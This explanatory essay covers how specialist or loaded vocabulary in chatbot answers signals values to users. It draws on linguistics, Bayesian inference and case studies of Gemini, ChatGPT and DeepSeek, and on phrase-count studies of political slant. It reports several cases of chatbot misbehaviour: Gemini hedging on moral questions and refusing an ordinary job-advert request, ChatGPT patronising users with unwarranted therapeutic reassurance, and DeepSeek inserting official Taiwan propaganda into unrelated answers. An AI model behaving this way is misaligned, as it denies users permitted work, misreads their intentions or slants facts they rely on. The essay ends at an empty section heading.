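# Specialist vocabulary in language models and how users read it as a sign of values

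## What a register is and how a word comes to signal values

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their answers contain many words that most people seldom use in conversation. An answer about a relative's drinking may use the phrase "alcohol use disorder", and one about border policy may refer to "undocumented immigrants". Some users take such phrases as a sign of what the model, or the company behind it, believes about drinking or borders. Whether that inference is sound depends on how people come to use particular words, and on whether language models come to use them in a similar way. Linguists and philosophers had studied the first question for decades before chatbots existed.

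A register is a way of speaking or writing that belongs to a setting or community, such as clinical, legal or casual language. Specialist vocabulary means the terms that one professional, academic or activist community uses much more than the general public does. A loaded term carries a judgement, or a link to one side of a dispute, in addition to its literal meaning. A term can be specialist but not loaded ("myocardial infarction"), loaded but not specialist ("anchor baby"), or, in the awkward cases, both.

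"Alcohol use disorder" comes from clinical language. Morris, Boness and Hartwell (2025), in *Key Terms and Concepts in Alcohol Use and Problems*, recommend it as the main term for more severe drinking problems and advise against "alcoholic" except where people apply the word to themselves. They also concede that the public hardly recognises the clinical term.

An academic example is "discourse", which in ordinary English means talk. Many scholars follow Michel Foucault in using it to mean a way of talking about something that also helps to create the thing, so a writer who mentions "discourses of addiction" implies that ways of talking about addiction help to create it.

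Activists promoted the term "undocumented immigrant". Its proponents argue that no person can be illegal, according to a blog post from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The post objects that most of these immigrants have many documents, such as library cards and driving licences, and proposes "misdocumented" as the accurate word. "Undocumented immigrant" and "illegal immigrant" are a contested pair, meaning two labels for roughly the same thing, each preferred by a different side.

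### Reference, judgement and membership

People argue over which of these terms to use largely because words do more than refer to things. But the two terms in a pair may also not refer to exactly the same thing. Current diagnostic criteria grade alcohol use disorder as mild, moderate or severe, while "alcoholic" suggests a sharp line between alcoholics and everyone else. A speaker can prefer the clinical phrase simply because it fits the facts better.

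A word can also express a judgment about what it refers to. Philosophers call a word thick when it both evaluates and describes, and thin when it does little except evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to a 1985 book by Bernard Williams. "Bad" is thin because calling an act bad condemns it without saying what sort of act it was. "Selfish" is thick because it also says that the person put herself ahead of others. Williams held that facts about the world guide the use of thick words, and that when such a word applies, this often gives someone a reason to act.

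Philosophers disagree about how firmly the judgement is attached to the word. Philippa Foot argued that it is attached very firmly. She said that an act that causes offence by indicating a lack of respect is rude, and that nobody can consistently accept the description and deny the word. Since calling an act rude condemns it, a plain description would lead straight to a condemnation. The common reply, which follows a model from R. M. Hare, applies the same inference to a word whose values many people reject. If an act is an overt sexual display, then it is lewd, and therefore bad in a way. Many people accept that an act is an overt sexual display but deny that it is therefore bad, without contradicting themselves. Foot's answer, of sorts, was that a person who declines to say "prune" does not make it false that the dried plum in front of her is a prune.

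People who reject the sexual morality behind "lewd" tend to avoid the word or put it in scare quotes, so a listener learns something about the values of someone who uses it sincerely. This holds even if, as some philosophers think, the judgement lies only in how people habitually use the word and is not part of its meaning. But habits differ between groups. Although "alcoholic" is a stigmatising label in most settings, Morris and colleagues describe members of Alcoholics Anonymous applying it to themselves, some of them as a way of managing shame. A listener at one of their meetings would be wrong to infer contempt from the word.

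A word also indicates something about the person who uses it, which linguists call indexical or social meaning. Silverstein (2004), in *"Cultural" Concepts and the Language-Culture Nexus*, gives a clear example that involves no judgement. He mentions "Durkheim", then points out that he gave no first name or dates and didn't explain that Durkheim was a French sociologist. The surname alone refers to the same man as the longer version would, but it also marks the writer, and any reader who needs no explanation, as members of a group.

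Silverstein's main example is a conversation in which one man gets another to reveal that he attended Loyola, a Jesuit university in Chicago, and then says that he also went to a Jesuit college. When Silverstein presented the exchange to audiences abroad, some listeners understood the English but missed its social meaning until he explained it at length. Social meaning depends on what the hearer knows about how different kinds of people talk.

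*An Introduction to Registers of Communication* (Agha and Frog, 2015) locates registers in the practices of the people who treat them as distinct, so a dictionary cannot settle which words belong to one. Agha uses "enregisterment" for the process by which a loose collection of habits comes to look like a distinct way of speaking. On this account, people who oppose a way of speaking can also help make it a register. If enough people complain about "activist language" and list its words, those words become a register, if they were not one already.

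Eckert's *Three Waves of Variation Study* (2012), drawing on Silverstein's earlier work, describes how a feature of speech comes to signal values. A population becomes noticeable, and other people pick out some feature of its speech. That feature comes to indicate membership on its own, and can then evoke the qualities or attitudes that people associate with the group. Outsiders can then use it for their own ends. Some Hong Kong journalists took up *tongzhi*, the gay community's preferred word for itself, and used it in a biased way. White American boys borrowed features of African American speech to lay claim to a kind of masculinity. Because this borrowing happens in several directions at once, a word acquires a cluster of related meanings, which Eckert calls its indexical field. The context determines which part of the cluster comes to the fore.

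Even ordinary word choices can have several social meanings. Burnett (2023), in *A Formal Semantics for Social Meaning*, points out that someone who says a delivery came at 9:03 instead of 9 may come across as knowledgeable or as pedantic. A French speaker who calls a woman *le professeur*, with the masculine article, may signal socially conservative views or just advanced age. The listener can't tell from the phrase alone and has to work out which reading fits this speaker on this occasion. Burnett models this as reasoning under uncertainty.

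### The euphemism treadmill

A word's associations also change over time. The best-known account of this is Pinker's (1994) *The Euphemism Treadmill*, an opinion piece for the New York Times. People coin a polite word for something distasteful or emotionally charged, but their feelings about the thing gradually attach to the new word, and eventually they need another. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site WIST, Pinker follows the sequence from "water closet" through "toilet", "bathroom" and "rest room" to "lavatory", and concludes that concepts, not words, are in charge. Others had noticed the pattern earlier. Wiktionary's entry for *euphemism treadmill* credits Sharon Henderson Taylor with a "euphemism cycle" in 1974. *Names and Things* (1916), an article in the periodical *The Hospital*, compares the renaming of madness to the labour of Sisyphus, because "lunacy" hid the horror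 for a while and then "insanity" had to replace it.

A technical term can still acquire stigma. In November 2021 a European network of seventeen national associations for the inherited condition fragile X agreed to work towards removing "retardation" from the names of the gene and protein behind it. *The Use of "Retardation" in FRAXA, FMRP, FMR1 and Other Designations* explains that a gene's name matters outside the laboratory because patients repeat it to friends, family and employers. Much of the stigma seems to come from everyday speech. In *Perceptions of mental health stigma toward diagnostic labels among health professionals*, which also surveyed users of mental health services, participants said that casual overuse of diagnostic labels had added stigma to their clinical meaning. A replacement can even end up worse than the term it replaced, as *"Special needs" is an ineffective euphemism*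 (2016) concluded about "special needs", particularly for people with no personal connection to disability.

It is less clear how much changing a label achieves in the meantime. *What should we call mental ill health?* reviews three experiments on near-synonyms such as "mental illness", "mental disorder" and "mental health problem". Two detected no difference in stigma, while the other found that people wanted more distance from someone with a "mental disorder". Pinker would predict roughly these results, since all the labels name one concept, but they would also be expected if these particular words had never differed much.

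Defenders of renaming mostly accept that the treadmill exists. In a passage quoted in Language Hat's *McWhorter on the Euphemism Treadmill*, the linguist John McWhorter calls it healthy because opinion changes more slowly than vocabulary and keeps catching up with each new term, so people should expect to renew their terms regularly. Morris and colleagues treat new wording as part of a broader reform, and they claim only that phrases such as "person with an alcohol use disorder" avoid the old stereotypes for the time being. On this view, a new term helps for some years, which seems enough to justify a measure that takes little effort, provided nobody expects it to be permanent.

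Pinker's account concerns the judgement a word expresses about a thing. The treadmill also changes what the word indicates about its user, and this probably matters more for inferences about speakers. The Cato Institute post describes "illegal alien" as an accurate legal term that people once used without political bias and that almost nobody but nativists uses now. The term's meaning didn't change, but other speakers switched to newer terms. A speaker who kept using the old term can therefore seem to have taken a political stance.

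A new term goes through the opposite change if it succeeds. At first only people committed to a cause use the term, so it identifies them, but it identifies hardly anyone once institutions adopt it. In 2023 New Jersey replaced "alcoholism", "drug addict" and similar terms in its statutes with "substance use disorder" and "person with substance use disorder". A lawyer there who uses the new terms may have views about stigma, or may be quoting the law.

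### How far one word should move a listener

Speaker inference is a listener's conclusion, drawn from wording, about who a speaker is or what the speaker believes. When the conclusion concerns a moral or political position, that position is the value stance the listener attributes to the speaker. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how strong such a conclusion should be. Write S for "the speaker holds the stance" and T for "the speaker uses the term". Then

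P(S given T) = P(T given S) × P(S) / [P(T given S) × P(S) + P(T given not S) × P(not S)]

Suppose that 30% of speakers hold the stance and 60% of them use the term. How strongly the term indicates the stance then depends on how many of the other speakers use it. The table shows 1,000 imaginary speakers, first for a term that 10% of the others use, then for one that 50% of them use.

| | Others use the term 10% of the time | Others use the term 50% of the time |
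| --- | --- | --- |
| Holders who use the term (of 300) | 180 | 180 |
| Others who use the term (of 700) | 70 | 350 |
| All users of the term | 250 | 530 |
| Share of users who hold the stance | 72% | 34% |

Hearing the narrow term raises the listener's estimate that the speaker holds those views from 30% to 72%, while the widely shared term raises it only to 34%. People who hold the views use the term equally often in both columns. So "people with those views always talk like that" may be true and still be poor evidence, because it leaves out how often people without those views talk like that too.

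Avoiding the term is also evidence. If the narrow term belongs to a contested pair and every speaker has to pick one of the two labels, 120 holders and 630 others pick the alternative, and the probability that one of these speakers holds the stance falls to 16%. Speakers then have no neutral choice, because a listener who knows the figures will revise their estimate after hearing either label.

Listeners can also count the same evidence twice, treating each clinical term in an answer as a separate clue when together the terms are closer to one clue. If a speaker used two narrow terms that were independent of each other once the stance was known, the probability of that stance would rise to about 94%. But terms from one register are seldom independent in this way. A nurse who learned "alcohol use disorder" in training probably learned "person with a substance use disorder" around the same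 time, so hearing the second phrase adds little evidence about the nurse's stance.

None of these percentages is a measurement, and in daily life listeners have to guess them from what they hear and read. Someone who has seen "undocumented" only in campaign leaflets will assume that few people other than campaigners say it, while someone who works in an immigration law office may assume that nearly everyone does. Both can reason correctly and still form opposite impressions of the same speaker.

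### Why a language model is an odd kind of speaker

Developers build the model behind a chatbot in stages. They first train it to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a very large amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. They then train it further on example answers, a stage called instruction tuning, which turns it into an assistant that responds to requests. Often they also gather ratings of its answers, from people or from other models, and adjust the model to give the kind of answer that scores well.

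People's vocabulary is informative about their values largely because of how they acquire it. They pick up a community's terms by spending time in it, and they tend either to share its views already or to come to share them. A base model learns the terms from text by clinicians, campaigners, the campaigners' opponents and the drafters of statutes, and it learns to continue all of these kinds of text. It will probably continue the opening of a case note in clinical language and the opening of a speech against amnesty with "illegal aliens". Since one model does both, the term mostly indicates what text came before it. This is a reason to put a model in the right-hand column of the table, where the word turns up often whether or not the stance is present.

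The argument is plausible, but it establishes less than it seems to. "30% of speakers" has no obvious meaning for a model. The nearest equivalent is a range of models that developers might have built, some of which lean to one side in their answers on policy. Holding a stance then has to mean something observable, such as a consistent lean in answers that don't contain the loaded term. The argument depends on whether models without the lean would use the term almost as often as models with it. Learning from text gives some reason to expect that they would, but also a reason to doubt it. In the training text, people who write "undocumented" tend to make certain arguments, so a model that learns the word may also learn the arguments that usually accompany it. Only experiments can settle which effect is stronger.

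A model's vocabulary can also reflect its developer's decisions. Developers decide which text to collect and which to filter out. They also write the example answers or hire people to write them, instruct the raters, and choose what to reward, and these later stages measurably change a model's style. If a chatbot says "person with an alcohol use disorder" even to a user who has just written "alcoholic", it is not continuing the text in the user's register. That probably results from a decision, or a series of small ones, by people who, unlike the model, have joined a community.

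Wording may well reveal a developer's choices, but those choices can have several motives. A developer might favour the clinical phrase because specialists recommend it, to avoid insulting users who drink, or out of political conviction. It is also possible that nobody at the company considered the phrase, and that raters who liked careful, formal answers brought the vocabulary in along with the formality. As with a human speaker, how strongly a term signals a stance depends on how likely a developer without that stance would have been to end up with the same term. For "alcohol use disorder", which diagnostic manuals use, this is very likely, and a user who hears politics in it is probably overreading. A term that one side of a dispute uses and no profession or legislature has adopted is harder to explain without the stance, so the user's suspicion deserves more weight.

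## Public disputes over a chatbot's wording

In February 2024 a specialist phrase used by Google's Gemini chatbot became international news. Gemini was already facing criticism that week because its image generator had been producing black Vikings and female popes, and on 22 February Google paused its generation of images of people. The next day Frank McCormick, a conservative commentator who posts as "Chalkboard Heresy", asked the text chatbot about paedophilia and posted screenshots of its answers on X.

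According to Fox News, McCormick asked Gemini "Is pedophilia wrong". Gemini replied that the question was "multifaceted" and needed more than a yes or no. It gave "minor-attracted person (MAP) status" as another name for paedophilia, which it defined as an involuntary attraction to prepubescent children, and added that attractions are not actions. McCormick then used the chatbot's term to ask whether minor-attracted people are evil. In the reply quoted in the Daily Mail's *Now Google's 'absurdly woke' Gemini AI refuses to condemn pedophilia as wrong* (2024), Gemini answered no, adding that many such people never harm a child and that generalising about whole groups can lead to "discrimination and prejudice".

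News outlets disagreed about what McCormick had asked. The Daily Mail reported that he asked whether it is wrong for adults to prey sexually on children, while The Washington Times (2024) reported that he asked whether it is wrong for adults to be attracted to minors. Hedging on the first question is indefensible, but a hedged answer to the second is close to what many clinicians would say. The question in Fox's report could mean either, because clinicians use "paedophilia" to mean an attraction and most other people use it to mean the abuse of children. Gemini's answer used the clinical sense, which explains much of the dispute even without the phrase "minor-attracted".

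Many readers took Gemini's answer as a defence of abusers. The Washington Times described an "apologist stance", and OutKick's *Google Gemini Won't Say Pedophilia Is Wrong* (2024) complained that the chatbot treated paedophiles "like a protected class". Dan Pulcrano, discussing the same screenshots in San Jose Inside's *Artificial Intelligence Thinks It's Perfectly Ready to Serve as Our Moral and Ethical Compass*, said the answer did call acting on the attraction clearly wrong. If he is right, the headlines were accurate that Gemini would not call the attraction itself wrong, but misleadingly implied that it would not condemn abuse.

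On Saturday a Google spokesperson told Fox that the answer was "appalling and inappropriate" and that an update would stop Gemini from showing it. The spokesperson did not say whether Google objected to the phrase, the hedging or the lack of a firmer condemnation.

### Where "minor-attracted person" came from

The American Psychiatric Association's manual uses "pedophilia" for the sexual interest, and since 2013 it has reserved "pedophilic disorder" for people who have acted on the interest or for whom it causes distress or difficulty with others. The newer phrase "minor-attracted person" is not a diagnosis, and it is broader, since a minor can be sixteen and the diagnosis concerns children who have not reached puberty. Gemini's "also known as" was therefore inaccurate, and the phrase replaced a word that clinicians and the public both already use.

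The phrase spread largely through people who have such attractions and professionals who work with them. B4U-ACT, a Maryland organisation that members of both groups founded in 2003 to make therapy easier to find, promoted it. Some researchers adopted it in the following decade, partly because they recruited participants through such organisations and partly because it covers several age ranges without implying that anyone has committed a crime. People who work on prevention have another reason to favour it, since someone who has never offended may be more willing to ask for help under a name that does not equate him with an abuser. But prevention doesn't depend on the phrase. Germany's Dunkelfeld project, which has offered treatment to people attracted to children since 2005, developed without using it, and a support group founded in 2012 for people committed to never offending calls itself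 Virtuous Pedophiles.

Some members of online forums who called themselves MAPs wanted to abolish the laws against sexual contact with children, while others on the same forums fiercely opposed this. In the late 2010s a few people on social media presented "MAP" as an identity with its own flag, and hoaxers circulated material meant to suggest that gay rights groups had welcomed them. Many people probably learned the term this way, as the slogan of those trying to make abuse respectable.

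That history and the wording of the phrase explain much of why readers heard endorsement. "Minor" is a legal word that draws attention away from the child, and "attracted" describes a feeling without mentioning harm. In the comments under Persona3Reload's *Rule*, a post on the discussion site Lemmy, one reader objected that the term turns paedophilia into an identity like "Person of Color". Gemini's answer made this reading easier by adding the word "status" and warning about discrimination. Another commenter replied that explaining how people come to have an attraction is not the same as calling it acceptable.

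As with "undocumented", how much people infer about a speaker from the term depends on where they have seen it before. Few of the people looking at McCormick's screenshots read research journals.

### Four possible answers

McCormick's screenshots contained both an unusual term and a hedged moral judgement, so it is hard to tell which caused the anger. Imagining four answers, one for each combination of unusual or plain wording and hedged or direct judgement, helps separate the two.

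| | No statement about abuse | With a statement about abuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist term | "Minor-attracted person (MAP) status is an involuntary attraction, and attractions are not actions." | The same sentence, followed by "Sexually abusing a child is always wrong." |
| Plain term | "Paedophilia is an involuntary attraction, and attractions are not actions." | The same sentence, followed by "Sexually abusing a child is always wrong." |

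When Fox's reporters put the question to Gemini themselves, the reply called paedophilia a serious mental health condition that can have devastating consequences for victims. It did not use the term "MAP" or say whether paedophilia is wrong. Fox described this as a similar response, only shorter. When the reporters asked again, the reply included the words "never right", and Fox treated it as more definitive. For this outlet, at least, removing the term was not enough to fix the answer, but adding a clear verdict mostly was.

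Two other Gemini replies caused an uproar the same week, though neither contained any specialist vocabulary. Asked whether Elon Musk's tweeted memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, Gemini replied that it was not possible to say, according to Brussels Signal's *Users keep attacking Google AI-tool, now over its text-only results* (2024). Fox reported a similar reply about Stalin and Libs of TikTok, a conservative social media account. In June three US senators wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Gemini's refusal "to acknowledge widely accepted truths". Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2024) mentions the Hitler comparison and an exchange about Hamas, but not the answer on paedophilia.

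An opening sentence that condemned abuse would therefore have removed most of the complaint, including the headline, but probably not all of it. In November 2021 Allyn Walker, a criminologist at Old Dominion University in Virginia, defended the phrase "minor-attracted people" in an interview as less stigmatising. When protests followed, Walker said that child sexual abuse is morally wrong and an inexcusable crime, which puts the case in the top right of the table. The protests continued, and Walker agreed to leave the university. The term was only part of the provocation, because Walker had also said that an attraction nobody chooses is neither moral nor immoral, a claim many people reject in any wording.

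The two changes may also interact. Readers may take "attractions are not actions" as a campaigner's line after "MAP status" but as a doctor's after "paedophilia". If so, "MAP status" did harm by making an ambiguous answer look less ambiguous.

### Whose words were they?

Gemini's wording could have come from imitation, from a developer's choice or from something like a position of the model's own. Imitation explains the distinction between attraction and action well, since people who write about prevention constantly draw it and a model trained on their text would learn it. It doesn't explain the hedging, because most text about paedophilia is not hedged. The hedging looks more like a result of later training, since much the same formula about complexity appeared in the answers about Musk and Stalin, where clinical literature could not have been the source.

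Such a habit results from developers' choices, whether or not they foresaw it. Pichai told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias". Reed Albergotti, who published the memo in Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024), blamed a botched attempt to make the model less biased and doubted that anyone at Google had wanted these results. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company did not know why the model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it, Fortune (2024) reported. Fabio Motoki, a lecturer at the University of East Anglia quoted in the Washington Times, suspected that the cause was the people Google recruits or the instructions it gives them, which could be true alongside the other explanations.

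The argument that Gemini's hedging reflected a position is that it did not hedge about everything. Brussels Signal reports that it called a comparison of Hitler with Barack Obama "inappropriate and misleading" and declined to write a job advert for an oil and gas lobby group. If Gemini was cautious mainly where a conservative would want a firm answer, that is evidence of a political lean, and the critics were partly right. It is much weaker evidence of a view about paedophilia. Gemini's answer on that subject changed from "multifaceted" to "never right" within about a day, so it was not a settled position, although Google's update may account for some of the change.

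### Therapy phrases in ChatGPT

Some disputes over register are not political. After OpenAI released GPT‑5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. Complaints about its successor, GPT‑5.2, centred on phrases that sounded like a therapist's. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* describes people on Reddit who felt "infantilized" when they asked for information and were told to breathe. Some cancelled their subscriptions.

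OpenAI conceded most of this on 3 March 2026 in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its announcement of a replacement model. The company admitted that the old tone could feel "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about users' intentions or emotions. In its example, someone asked why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT‑5.2 began by assuring them that "you're not broken", though nobody had suggested they were. Denying something normally implies that someone had the idea in mind, so this kind of reassurance implies that the speaker had considered the possibility.

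The phrases probably have a clinical origin. In October 2025 OpenAI said that more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, some by writing ideal responses and some by rating the model's. A sample reply in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) answers a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. It suggests slow breaths and says that the experience doesn't mean the user is "crazy", which seems right for that user. OpenAI also asked its models to pay closer attention to indirect signs of risk, which would probably produce more false alarms. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If wording suited to those users spread to everyone, nearly everyone would find it out of place.

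OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows that a style can spread like this. It traces a surge in mentions of goblins and gremlins to an optional "Nerdy" personality. During training, a reward meant to encourage that personality tended to favour answers with creature metaphors. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. As creature mentions became more common in answers with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. OpenAI has published no comparable analysis of "you're not broken", so the clinical explanation remains a guess, supported by the timing and the resemblance.

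If the guess is right, OpenAI chose to imitate clinicians' phrases in only one setting, so their appearance elsewhere doesn't show that anyone at the company thinks its customers are fragile. Users still had good reason to object, because an answer that treats a person as distressed is patronising whatever its author believes.

Removing the phrases did not entirely remove the assumption behind them. GPT‑5.3's answer about San Francisco drops "you're not broken" but still includes "You might not be the problem" and "Not a personal failure". Eric Hal Schwartz gave both models the same five prompts for TechRadar's *These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty of 'cringe'*. When he said he had burnt his toast, the older model assured him that one slice "does not define your life", while the newer one began by saying that burning toast happens to everyone. Schwartz found this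 better but still needlessly soothing. In *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (May 2026), OpenAI again promised "a more natural conversational tone".

### DeepSeek on Taiwan

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and journalists, including some at the Guardian, soon asked its chatbot about Taiwan. The answers described the island as an inalienable part of China since ancient times and condemned "separatist" activity. Some used "we" to express firm opposition, as a foreign ministry spokesman would.

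These are official set phrases. The preamble to China's constitution calls Taiwan part of the country's "sacred territory", and a 2022 government white paper states that it has belonged to China since ancient times. Even a single word can favor one side. The Chinese government uses "reunification", which implies that Taiwan and the People's Republic were once united, while people who point out that the People's Republic has never governed the island tend to say "unification".

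Imitation can explain some of this, since mainland Chinese publications almost always use the official terms. It explains less when the question is in English, because English-language news reports usually call Taiwan a self-governing island that China claims, and a model that merely continued text in the user's register would probably write something similar. A choice by the developer is the better explanation, though Chinese rules for public chatbots limit that choice by forbidding content that undermines national unity. The behaviour was also present in the model itself, not just in a filter in DeepSeek's app. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained further to remove such responses. One of its examples was a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, to which the original model had responded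 with Beijing's case on Taiwan and very little about shares.

A user who reads a political position into DeepSeek's wording is right. Replacing "reunification" with "unification" would make the answer sound less official, but it would still assert that Taiwan belongs to China. The term is much harder to separate from the moral judgement here than it was with Gemini. The answer doesn't reveal what anyone at DeepSeek believes, because an engineer who privately favoured Taiwanese independence would have had to ship much the same chatbot.

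### What case reports cannot show

People post the chatbot answers that shock them and not the ordinary ones, so screenshots can't show how often a chatbot gives outrageous answers. Suppose 50,000 people each ask a chatbot twenty awkward questions, and one answer in 10,000 is outrageous. That makes a hundred outrageous screenshots, enough for a week of news coverage, even though 99.99% of the answers were acceptable. A chatbot that fails far more often could also produce a hundred if fewer people tested it.

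Many reports can rest on only a few observations. *Google Gemini AI Accused of Ideological Bias and Misinformation in Content Moderation*, an entry in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents, is based on five articles from sites such as ZeroHedge and NaturalNews. Four have almost the same headline about a single answer on communism. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and harm assessment.

The prompts were also unusual. People asked a chatbot to rank Hitler against a man who posts memes because they expected a bad answer. Such questions are a fair way to find faults, but they are a poor guide to what ordinary users see and may push a model towards its most defensive phrasing. A follow-up question can also introduce the disputed term, as McCormick's did when he asked about "minor-attracted people". If the chatbot then repeats the term, it may only be copying the user's wording.

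The largest gap in the evidence from these disputes is that nobody showed one group of readers an answer with the specialist term and another group the same answer with the plain one. Some users compared prompts that differed by a word. Brussels Signal describes one who told Gemini "I'm proud to be half-white" and then "I'm proud to be half-black", and received a caution for the first and congratulations for the second. This is a sensible test of whether a model treats two groups alike, though with only one reply to each sentence, the difference could be due to chance. It does not test how readers respond to a term, because the replies also differed in substance. OpenAI's before-and-after examples have the same problem, because the new answers changed in length, content and tone.

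## Counts of the vocabulary in model output

Counting a term across thousands of answers shows how often a chatbot uses it, which screenshots can't do. A researcher gives each model the same prompts, keeps every answer and compares the words with a list chosen to represent a community's vocabulary. The choice of list or prompts can produce an apparent lean toward that community that has little to do with the model.

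### Phrases from speeches in Congress

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared the output of 28 models with the language of Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress. The method comes from *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010), which scored American newspapers by how closely their wording resembled each party's. A newspaper that wrote "death tax" counted as closer to the Republicans, and one that wrote "estate tax" as closer to the Democrats.

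Rozado started from remarks in the Congressional Record between 2010 and 2022. He deleted common words such as "and", along with words that Congress overuses, such as "chairman", and counted every remaining pair of adjacent words. He then gave each pair a score based on Pearson's chi-square statistic, which measures how far the parties' use of it differs. If Republicans use a phrase r times and Democrats use it d times, and R and D are the counts of all the other phrases each party uses, the score is

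(r × D − d × R)² / [(r + d) × (r + R) × (d + D) × (R + D)]

This formula ranks phrases in almost the same order as the simpler (r − d)² / (r + d) when both parties speak roughly the same amount and the phrases are rare. The table applies the simpler formula to three imaginary phrases.

| | Republican uses | Democratic uses | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase A | 90 | 10 | 64 |
| Phrase B | 9 | 1 | 6.4 |
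| Phrase C | 900 | 700 | 25 |

Phrase C outranks phrase B because C is so common, even though Democrats use C nearly as often as Republicans do. A phrase can therefore score high even if both parties use it. The lists include everyday expressions such as "health insurance" (Democratic) and "fiscal year" (Republican).

To discard phrases that hardly anyone uses outside Congress, Rozado kept only phrases that were among the 200,000 most common word pairs in 65,000 New York Times articles. He also dropped the 100 most common pairs, which are mostly generic ones such as city names. The 1,000 highest-scoring phrases for each party became his two lists.

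Each model then wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, and 15 comments on each of 290 public figures, including presidents, judges and journalists. That makes 5,160 texts per model, of which 84% are about public figures.

Finally, Rozado used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how often the 2,000 phrases occurred in a model's texts and in each party's speeches. This measure is zero when two sets of relative frequencies are identical and increases as they become more different. For two sets P and Q with average M, it equals half the sum of P × log(P/M) over all the phrases, plus half the sum of Q × log(Q/M). A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means that its phrase frequencies are closer to the Democrats'.

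All 20 chatbots scored closer to the Democrats. The six base models did too, but by much less. The other two, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, were experimental models trained further on slanted text. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases, while RightwingGPT leaned only slightly towards Republican ones.

Rozado's ranking of individual chatbots averages the phrase score with three other measures: the politics of the recommendations, the tone of the comments on public figures, and answers to political quizzes. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b ranked as the least slanted, followed by an early version of xAI's Grok. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was sixth of the 20 and GPT-4o seventeenth. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash came last, so Google made both the least and the most slanted chatbots on the list, which makes it harder to infer a company's politics from its models. All of these models are now old,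 and the ranking is weak evidence about their successors.

### Topics, labels and source material

A phrase can get onto a party's list because the party's members prefer it to a rival label for the same thing, as with "death tax", or because they talk about its subject more. Only the first reason concerns wording. Of the fourteen phrases that Rozado gives as his main examples, "illegal immigrants" is plainly one of two competing labels, "job creators" is a loaded term for employers, and "affordable care" echoes the name of a law. Most of the rest, including "domestic violence", "minimum wage", "southern border" and "national defense", are the normal names of things, so a conservative writing about the minimum wage would have to call it that too.

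Suppose that Democrats say "gun violence" four times as often as "southern border", and that Republicans do the reverse. A model that says "gun violence" once in every answer about guns and "southern border" once in every answer about the border will score as neutral if it gets equal numbers of questions on the two subjects. If it gets twice as many about guns, it will score as Democratic, even though it words its answers the same way.

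Something like this probably affected the real scores, but it is hard to say by how much. "Voting rights" is on the Democratic list and was also one of the 27 topics, so some prompts contained a partisan phrase that the answer could repeat. Other topics, such as states' rights and second amendment rights, presumably shifted scores in the opposite direction. The comments on public figures raise a similar problem, because an accurate account of a senator who campaigned on gun violence has to mention gun violence.

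The scores are much more reliable for comparing models than for judging whether any one model is neutral. Every model wrote about the same topics and people, but a score of zero may not mean neutrality. Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases may just be more common in everyday English, in which case any model that writes ordinary prose would look somewhat Democratic. RightwingGPT's result fits this explanation, since it was trained on right-leaning text and its score only just reaches the Republican side. Part of every other model's score may therefore be a baseline unrelated to politics.

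His main evidence for the method comes from a million articles from 48 news outlets. The phrase scores correlated strongly (r = 0.80) with bias ratings of the outlets by AllSides, a company that classifies news media as left, centre or right. This is good evidence that phrase counts pick up slant in newspapers. But part of a newspaper's slant is its choice of topics, whereas a chatbot mostly writes about what it is asked.

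The phrase scores do agree with the other three measures, none of which counts partisan phrases. Chatbots that sounded like Democrats also tended to make left-leaning recommendations, at least according to GPT-4o mini, the model Rozado used to classify them. This agreement makes it harder to dismiss the counts as an artefact of topics, though it doesn't show that any particular word is a reliable sign of political lean.

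Researchers can control for topic by having models write about the same documents. For *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (2024), Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh gave four models 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Each model summarized every article three times: from a Democratic point of view, from a Republican point of view, and with no instruction about politics. The partisan summaries used predictably different words, such as "comprehensive" and "reform" in the Democratic summaries on immigration and "security" and "fence" in the Republican ones.

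The researchers then trained one classifier to tell the default summaries from the Democratic ones and another to tell them from the Republican ones. A classifier is less accurate when the two sets are more alike. The default summaries tended to be closer to the Democratic versions, and the gap in accuracy between the two classifiers was largest on guns, at about 9.5 percentage points.

This rules out the model's choice of subject as the explanation, but not the source articles, which Vijay and colleagues collected through Google News. If most of the articles used the phrase "gun violence", a faithful summary would use it too and would resemble the Democratic version. The comparison also depends on each model's version of Republican writing. If that version is a caricature, even a neutral summary will differ greatly from it.

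Counting also doesn't capture how a writer uses a phrase. An essay that ridicules the term "job creators" scores the same as one that uses it sincerely. *Bridging Dictionary* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2024) is a guide for journalists to 796 terms that both American parties use on Twitter. It includes a term if the parties differed in how often they used it or in how positive their tweets containing it were. Rozado's method could detect only differences in frequency.

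Even a sound measure of slant may not reveal the beliefs of the people in charge. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that readers' preferences explained about a fifth of the variation in newspapers' slant, while the owner's identity explained far less. Newspapers seem to have used the words their customers liked. Chatbot companies also have customers and, unlike newspapers, train their products on ratings of individual answers.

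### Labels for people who use drugs or alcohol

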